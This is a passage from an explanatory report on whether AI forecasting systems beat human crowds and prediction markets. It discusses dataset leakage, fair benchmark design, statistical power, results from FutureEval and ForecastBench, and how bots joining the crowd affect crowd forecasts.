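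The same selection distorts corrections to the crowd's forecasts. Suppose the crowd correctly gives 30% to events with deadlines far in the future. Nearly all the questions that have already resolved will have resolved Yes, so a correction fitted to them might raise 30% to 95%. On new questions of the same kind, that would add 0.42 to the expected Brier score.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. In practice, this usually means the scheduled deadline must have passed. This rule excludes the question about Sudan, even though its answer is known, because a matching question with the answer No could not have been included.

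Questions that an AI writes from news articles after the events have a related bias, because news articles mostly cover things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand, so its existence suggests that the answer is Yes.

Paleka and colleagues measured such clues by training DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to predict outcomes from the questions' wording alone. The answers were split equally between Yes and No, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 55% of the time on Metaculus questions, 59% on Manifold questions and over 80% on one set of questions written from news articles.

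### Comparing models with Manifold at the same date

Douven's July 2026 study shows how much the date of the crowd forecast can matter. It tested 15 language models without search on 208 Manifold questions that resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. Douven compared the models with each market's final price, then with the price at each model's knowledge cutoff. The final prices had a Brier score of 0.098.

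| Model and cutoff | Model's Brier score | Price at the cutoff | Market's lead, final price | Market's lead, price at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, August 2025 | 0.273 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 0.141 |
| Gemini Flash, January 2025 | 0.286 | 0.142 | 0.188 | 0.144 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, September 2024 | 0.328 | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.124 |
| Mistral 7B, March 2023 | 0.413 | 0.230 | 0.315 | 0.183 |
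| Average of all 15 models, August 2025 | 0.266 | 0.132 | 0.168 | 0.134 |

The average of the models had a Brier score 2.72 times that of the final prices and 2.01 times that of the August 2025 prices. For GPT-5.4 Mini, using the earlier price removed almost half of the market's lead. But every model still did worse than the market, with scores 1.61 to 2.64 times as high. Douven concludes that the market's advantage comes both from combining what many traders know and from having newer information.

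However, the comparison is not well matched for the models with the latest cutoffs. By August 2025, 156 of the 208 questions had resolved. For those, the last price before the cutoff is the final price, so the traders may already have known the answer. The models' training data may also have included it.

The increase in the market's score from 0.098 to 0.132 must therefore come from the 52 questions that were still open, where the August price was about 0.14 worse than the final price. If those markets ended up as accurate as the rest, their August prices scored roughly 0.23, not much better than always answering 50%. The models were probably still worse, since their average forecast scored 0.313 on 94 questions that resolved after September 1, 2025, about half of them from the original set. But on questions that were truly open, the models' score may have been well below twice the market's.

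At the earliest cutoffs, some markets did not exist yet or had no trades. For these, Douven used the opening price, which is 50% unless the market's creator sets a different one. This affected about 55 questions for the four models with the earliest cutoffs and 13 for those with the latest. When Douven left out every question whose price had not moved by the cutoff, the market still beat all 15 models. The average ratio hardly changed (1.94 compared with 1.95), though Mistral's fell from 1.80 to 1.50.

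The prompt may have contained another clue. In Douven's example, the model is told that a statement about the end of January 2026 "was evaluated as of" November 14, 2025. The paper does not explain whether the question opened or resolved on that date. If it resolved then, a model could infer that the event had happened early.

### Building a dataset without these leaks

A trainer can avoid most of these problems by making every choice from information that was available when the question opened:

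1. Choose a period, such as January to June 2025, and collect every question that opened in it, including those that are still open and those the platform canceled.
2. Set the forecast dates by counting from the opening date, for example 1, 7, 30 and 90 days later. Skip dates after the scheduled close, after the event became public or after the question resolved.
3. For each forecast date, take the last crowd forecast recorded before it. Store the exact times of the opening, the forecast, the snapshot, the event, the scheduled close and the official resolution.
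4. Use a question's outcome only if its scheduled deadline has passed. In December 2026, a question with a deadline in December 2025 qualifies whether the answer was Yes or No. A question with a deadline in 2030 does not, even if it has already resolved.
5. Put all forecasts on the same question in either the training set or the test set, and start the test only after the last training question has resolved.

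The trainer should also save each question's original wording and deadline, because platforms can change them. Jia and colleagues' records of the 2024 election markets contain the information as it stood in September 2026, which may differ from what traders saw at the time.

The fifth step prevents the model from learning about the test period through its training questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who won an election and then has to predict who will win the primaries. Jia and colleagues sorted their markets by settlement date, so a test market's first snapshot could come months before some of the training markets settled. Halawi and colleagues used a stricter split, in which every test question opened after the last training question had resolved.

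If a trainer uses only questions whose deadlines have passed, they lose recent questions with long horizons. They could instead shorten the deadlines, for example from "before 2036" to "before January 2024", so that every question has a definite answer by that date. But the crowd's forecast was for the original deadline, so the trainer cannot use it as a label or benchmark for the new question.

The trainer can look for remaining leaks by plotting the crowd's Brier score against the number of days until resolution. The score normally improves gradually, as in the basketball markets. A sudden improvement a few days before resolution, like the drop from 0.64 to 0.0001 in the minister's market, suggests that some snapshots were taken after the event. The trainer should then look up when each event became public and remove the snapshots taken after that.

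Dropping every snapshot from the last week before resolution instead would be a mistake. Suppose the crowd gives 30% to each of 100 questions on a certain date, and 30 of the events happen, 5 of them within a week. Dropping those 5 questions leaves 25 Yes answers out of 95, or 26%, so the crowd's accurate forecasts would look too high. Removing snapshots taken after an event does not have this effect, because anyone could have applied that rule on the forecast date.

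Another check is to train a small model on only the opening date, the forecast date and the scheduled close. Some success is legitimate, since an event is more likely to happen by a later deadline. But if the model does much better on the historical questions than on new ones it answers while they are still open, the dates are probably revealing outcomes.

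## Have trained forecasters beaten the crowd in fair tests?

Few published tests meet all four conditions for a fair comparison with the crowd. The first is that the model forecasts questions nobody can answer yet, which is the surest way to prevent leakage. The second is that both forecasts are made at the same moment, so that neither side has newer information. The test should also include a recalibrated crowd forecast as a second baseline, and enough questions to distinguish skill from luck.

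In 2024, a forecasting system called 539 had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 Metaculus questions, while the crowd scored 0.0952. Recalibration improved the system's score to 0.0934, which put it ahead. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, points out that the system's developers did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts for comparison. The questions had also resolved before the test, and Halawi did not find the same result on a different set of questions.

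Alur and colleagues made a fairer comparison between the AIA Forecaster and superforecasters. They extremized the superforecasters' pooled forecasts by whatever amount gave the best score. The AIA Forecaster still did better, though this test also used questions that had already resolved.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model improves on the crowd's Brier score by 0.005 on average, and the improvement varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over n independent questions, the average improvement has a standard error of 0.10/√n. For the 95% interval to exclude zero, n must be at least

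(1.96 × 0.10 / 0.005)² ≈ 1,500.

Even then, a model with a true gain of 0.005 would get a statistically significant result only half the time, because its measured gain would fall below 0.005 by chance the other half.

| True gain in Brier score | Questions for a 50% chance of a significant result | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1,540 | 3,140 |
| 0.01 | 380 | 780 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 200 |
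| 0.03 | 40 | 90 |

The standard deviation depends mostly on how much the model and the crowd disagree. If their forecasts differ by d on an event with a true probability of p, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)) from chance alone. For an event with even odds, that is 0.10 when they disagree by 10 percentage points and 0.20 when they disagree by 20. The larger disagreement requires four times as many questions, or about 6,100 to detect a gain of 0.005.

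These numbers assume that the questions are independent. Five forecasts on the same market, or five markets that depend on the same election, may add little more information than one.

### Models trained on outcomes alone

Several groups have trained forecasters on outcomes without crowd labels. In the Polymarket experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the model that matched o1 had learned from about 10,000 real questions and 100,000 synthetic ones, and its calibration error was half of o1's. In a second paper from 2025, Turtel and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The main comparisons in both papers were with other language models, and neither paper established that a trained model had beaten a crowd.

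Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions that asked whether an event would happen by a certain date. Research agents gathered the evidence for each question before training began. Mantic based the reward on the Brier score and used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which avoids the distortion that Bereket and Leskovec found.

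Mantic tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. Always answering 50% would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved Yes in the previous tournament, would score 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The probability the model typically gave to what happened rose from 65% to 69%. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points to the score.

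This comparison did not include a crowd. The training questions also ran until December 2025, months after the test questions, so the model may have picked up facts about the test period from later questions. In the tournament's human benchmark, professional forecasters led a team of the best bots by 20 points, on a scale where Mantic's gain from training is worth about 5. This suggests that the trained model may still have been well behind the professionals, but the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different questions and different bots.

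The newest experiment does include a crowd, and the crowd clearly won. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to search and forecast, using the outcomes of 2,113 Polymarket questions, and tested it on 265 later ones. The model could make up to three web searches per question, read pages and look up financial data, while filters blocked later information and prediction market prices.

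| Forecaster | All 265 questions | 104 questions with prices of 30% to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.254 | 0.274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.256 | 0.281 |
| Market price | 0.189 | 0.232 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Afifi and colleagues emphasize that the trained model outscored Claude and three other leading models at about 5% of Claude's cost. But it beat Claude by only 0.002, and answering 50% on every question would have beaten both. Training improved calibration, and the share of questions the model answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

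The market's lead comes partly from newer information, because traders had current news while the model often worked with very old information. In one example, the model had to forecast on June 11, 2026 whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The filter rejected the pages the model tried to open, and the model searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign. It answered 20%, and the question resolved No, so it earned a good score with evidence almost two years out of date. When models could see the market price, their scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, and none reliably beat the price.

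The company Lightning Rod also trains its Foresight models on outcomes. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Foresight-32B scored 0.179 on held-out Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for a Qwen model seven times its size, and later ranked first in the sports section of a live benchmark. Neither result compares the model with a crowd. When Murphy gave Foresight-32B market prices, its forecasts were slightly worse than the prices.

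### Live tests against markets and Metaculus forecasters

The AIA Forecaster's test on 64 live markets met the first two conditions, and the system beat the market price by 0.011. Even if the per-question standard deviation was as low as 0.10, the standard error would be 0.0125, larger than the lead. Alur and colleagues also had about 1,750 live forecasts on markets that had not yet closed, but they could only measure how closely these agreed with the market price, not how accurate they were. On the larger historical set of 322 markets, the system trailed the price by 0.015.

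Mantic's system beat the Metaculus community forecast and most of the participating professional forecasters in the Fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. Thinking Machines says Mantic did this without fine-tuning. The Cup has about fifty questions, so by the calculation above, it could reliably detect only a gain of about 0.04 or more in Brier score, and nobody expects a gain nearly that large against a good crowd.

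AI systems have risen further in the Cup since then. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). When the summer Cup ended in September, AI systems took the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

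A forecaster can win the Cup by outscoring every other entrant without outscoring their pooled forecast. More than 1,100 people entered the spring Cup, and with so many entrants and so few questions, the winner is usually both skilled and lucky. On Metaculus's main site, entrants can see the community forecast once the site reveals it, so a bot can start from it. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

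FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series for bots, has a stricter design. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how ten professional forecasters had three days to answer each question in a private tournament. The bots received the same question for the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so luck on the comparison questions did not help a bot get onto the team. It then took the median forecast of each team for yes-or-no questions and scored the bots with

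100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probabilities each team gave to what actually happened.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
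| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the correct outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it 0.3% less. The last interval in the table is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson (2026) reports for the summer result in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. That result is a statistical tie, but the interval is wide enough that either team could have a meaningful advantage.

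The professionals' pooled forecast comes from a small, carefully chosen crowd. The bots had to pool their own forecasts to match it, and they have not clearly beaten it. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot in the summer. Metaculus has not recalibrated either team's forecasts in this comparison, so calibration could explain some of the remaining difference in either direction.

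### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Nine months earlier, the best model had scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better).

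The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and 0.14 to 0.16 for the others. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference between the model and the human forecasters, which can happen because they are equally good or because there are too few questions. The human forecasts date from July 2024. Because people and models answered different questions, the Forecasting Research Institute has to make a statistical adjustment to compare them. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in fall 2026.

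Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on both discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable because a system that ties with people working under those conditions may not match a team that can revise its forecasts.

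Parity with superforecasters also leaves open whether either group beat the market. Dominus tested this for 527 ForecastBench entries. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Two came close:

| Entry | Brier score compared with the market price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 0.022 better | 0.006 to 0.040 better |
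| Superforecasters' median | 0.017 better | 0.002 to 0.035 better |

For this comparison, ForecastBench's scoring rule uses the price from the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as using the older price shown to forecasters. The newer price is too strict a benchmark for a model that saw only the older one, but it is the right benchmark for Cassi's system, which searches for current news.

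Cassi's result is therefore the best live evidence that an AI system can improve on a market price from the same date. Its p-value is 0.004 when considered alone, which Dominus argues is appropriate because the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi three weeks earlier. But the institute did so because Cassi topped the leaderboard, presumably on many of the same questions, so the choice was not independent of the result. A high score among hundreds of entries is partly luck, so the real advantage is probably smaller than 0.022.

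The comparison also used raw market prices, and a simple recalibration might have narrowed the gap. However, about half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where recalibration barely changes the Brier score. Cassi may also have used the price as an input. If so, its lead shows that it can improve a crowd forecast, but not that it can match the crowd without seeing one.

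A *Financial Times* test gave a less favorable result. According to Good Judgment's summary, the newspaper compared an AI system's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024 with the market's. The system did about as well as the market but no better, and its written explanations cited market prices as a major source. The Fed meets about eight times a year, so the test covered at most about fourteen decisions.

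### What the successful systems learned from

We can learn little from most of these live results about training on both crowd forecasts and outcomes. The AIA Forecaster uses general-purpose models, and its developers did not train it on crowd forecasts or outcomes. Mantic also beat the community forecast with a system that had no such training. Of the non-Metaculus makers of FutureEval's spring bots who answered a survey, the ten most successful all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts.

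Some newer ForecastBench entries include trained models. Torchcast, whose entries led the preliminary ranking in July, combines its own trained models with commercial ones. But that ranking covers only questions generated from data such as stock prices and economic statistics, which have no crowd forecast to beat. Lightning Rod reported in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the gap between models and superforecasters on ForecastBench was beginning to close. If its newer models were trained the same way as Foresight-32B, the narrowing gap is evidence for training on outcomes alone.

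One live experiment used the crowd forecast as a proxy label, although it changed only a prompt. Metaculus searched for a prompt that would bring GPT-4.1's answers closer to the community forecast. The new prompt did better than the original when Metaculus scored both against the community forecast. But it did worse in the Fall 2025 bot tournament, which scored forecasts against outcomes, earning 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the original.

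Each prompt was used to answer about 350 questions. In a later tournament, most bots' averages had margins of error of three or four points after about 300 questions, so the gap between the prompts may be luck. The result still shows that closer agreement with the crowd does not guarantee better forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions several possible explanations, including out-of-date community forecasts and a sample of questions that differed from the tournament's. It also argues that the best bots have less to learn from the community forecast as they approach its accuracy.

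If a model is already as accurate as the crowd, training it to copy the crowd's forecasts exactly won't make it more accurate. Training it on both outcomes and crowd forecasts still can if its errors differ from the crowd's, just as combining the forecasts of two equally good forecasters can beat both. Measuring the gain would require entering two versions of the same model in a live tournament, one trained on outcomes alone and the other on outcomes and crowd forecasts. No published test appears to have done this.

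### Profits from trading

An AI company might also cite its trading profits as evidence that its system can beat prediction markets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* acknowledges that people may be skeptical of AI startups' claims about their own progress.

Trading profits are weaker evidence than a tournament score, mainly because nobody knows how many traders tried and failed. Suppose 1,000 people with no skill each start with $100 and bet everything on a 50-cent contract, ten times in a row. On average, about one of them will win all ten bets and finish with $102,400. That person's account statement will look impressive, and the others will have no reason to publish theirs. In a tournament, the organizers score every entrant on the same questions and publish the losers' results too.

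Profits also depend on much more than forecast accuracy. A trader can make money without a better probability than the crowd's, by reacting to news a few seconds before others or by offering to buy slightly below the market price and sell slightly above it. Bet sizes matter too, because one large win can outweigh many small losses. And because traders choose which markets to enter, a system could be much less accurate than the crowd on most questions and still profit by betting only on the few where it is more accurate.

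A model can also lose money when its forecasts are better than the market price, so a record of losses does not prove that its forecasts were worse. For example, if a contract trades at 70 cents and a model correctly puts the probability at 71%, buying the contract gains an average of 1 cent before fees, which is less than Kalshi's fee of 1.5 cents.

Trading records would be more informative if a company announced its strategy in advance and published every trade, along with the model's probability and the market price at the time. Others could then calculate Brier scores for the model and the market, and check whether the profit came from a few large bets.

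### When bots join the crowd

As bots improve, they also join the crowd. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* invited readers to enter bots to compete alongside people. Excluding bot accounts would not remove AI's influence from the crowd forecast, because many people consult language models before they answer. In one study of 991 people, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

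Good bots make the crowd forecast a better proxy label, but many mediocre ones can make it worse. In FutureEval's summer season, the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but the pooled forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. Adding bots does little to average out their errors when the errors are similar. If the correlation between any two bots' errors is 0.8, the average of 1,000 bots is about as noisy as the average of 1.25 independent forecasters.

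The way a platform pools forecasts can give bots disproportionate influence. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a bot that updates every day counts for more than a person who answered a month ago. A median can also shift abruptly. If eleven people say 30% and ten bots say 40%, the median is 30%. If one person leaves and one more bot joins, it becomes 40%.

If bots built on a model contribute to the crowd forecast, a trainer who uses that forecast as a label may be training the model partly on its own earlier answers. Suppose people say 30%, the bots say 50%, and the two groups have equal weight, so the crowd forecast is 40%. A model trained to match the crowd will answer 40%, and once the bots use the new version, the crowd forecast falls to 35%. Each round halves the distance between the model and the people. If the bots have 90% of the weight, each round removes only a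 tenth of the remaining distance.

This process returns the model to the people's forecast only if the people do not change theirs. If they also shift halfway toward the crowd forecast each round, with equal weights, both groups will settle at about 37%. They will then agree without having learned anything new about the event. Resolved outcomes avoid this problem because what happens seldom depends on who made the forecast.

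Bots also make the crowd a less useful benchmark. Suppose the true probability is 30%, people forecast 40% and the model forecasts 30%. The model's expected Brier score is then 0.01 better. If copies of the model make up half of the crowd, the crowd forecast is 35% and the lead shrinks to 0.0025. Distinguishing this smaller lead from chance would take about four times as many questions.

No published study appears to have measured how much bots have changed crowd forecasts. A platform that stores individual forecasts could calculate the crowd forecast with and without bot accounts, and trainers could compare the two on resolved questions. Outsiders cannot make this comparison on a market whose operator does not reveal which accounts are automated. They can check whether a recalibration formula fitted to older prices still works on recent ones, but a change could have causes other than bots,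 such as traders correcting a known bias.
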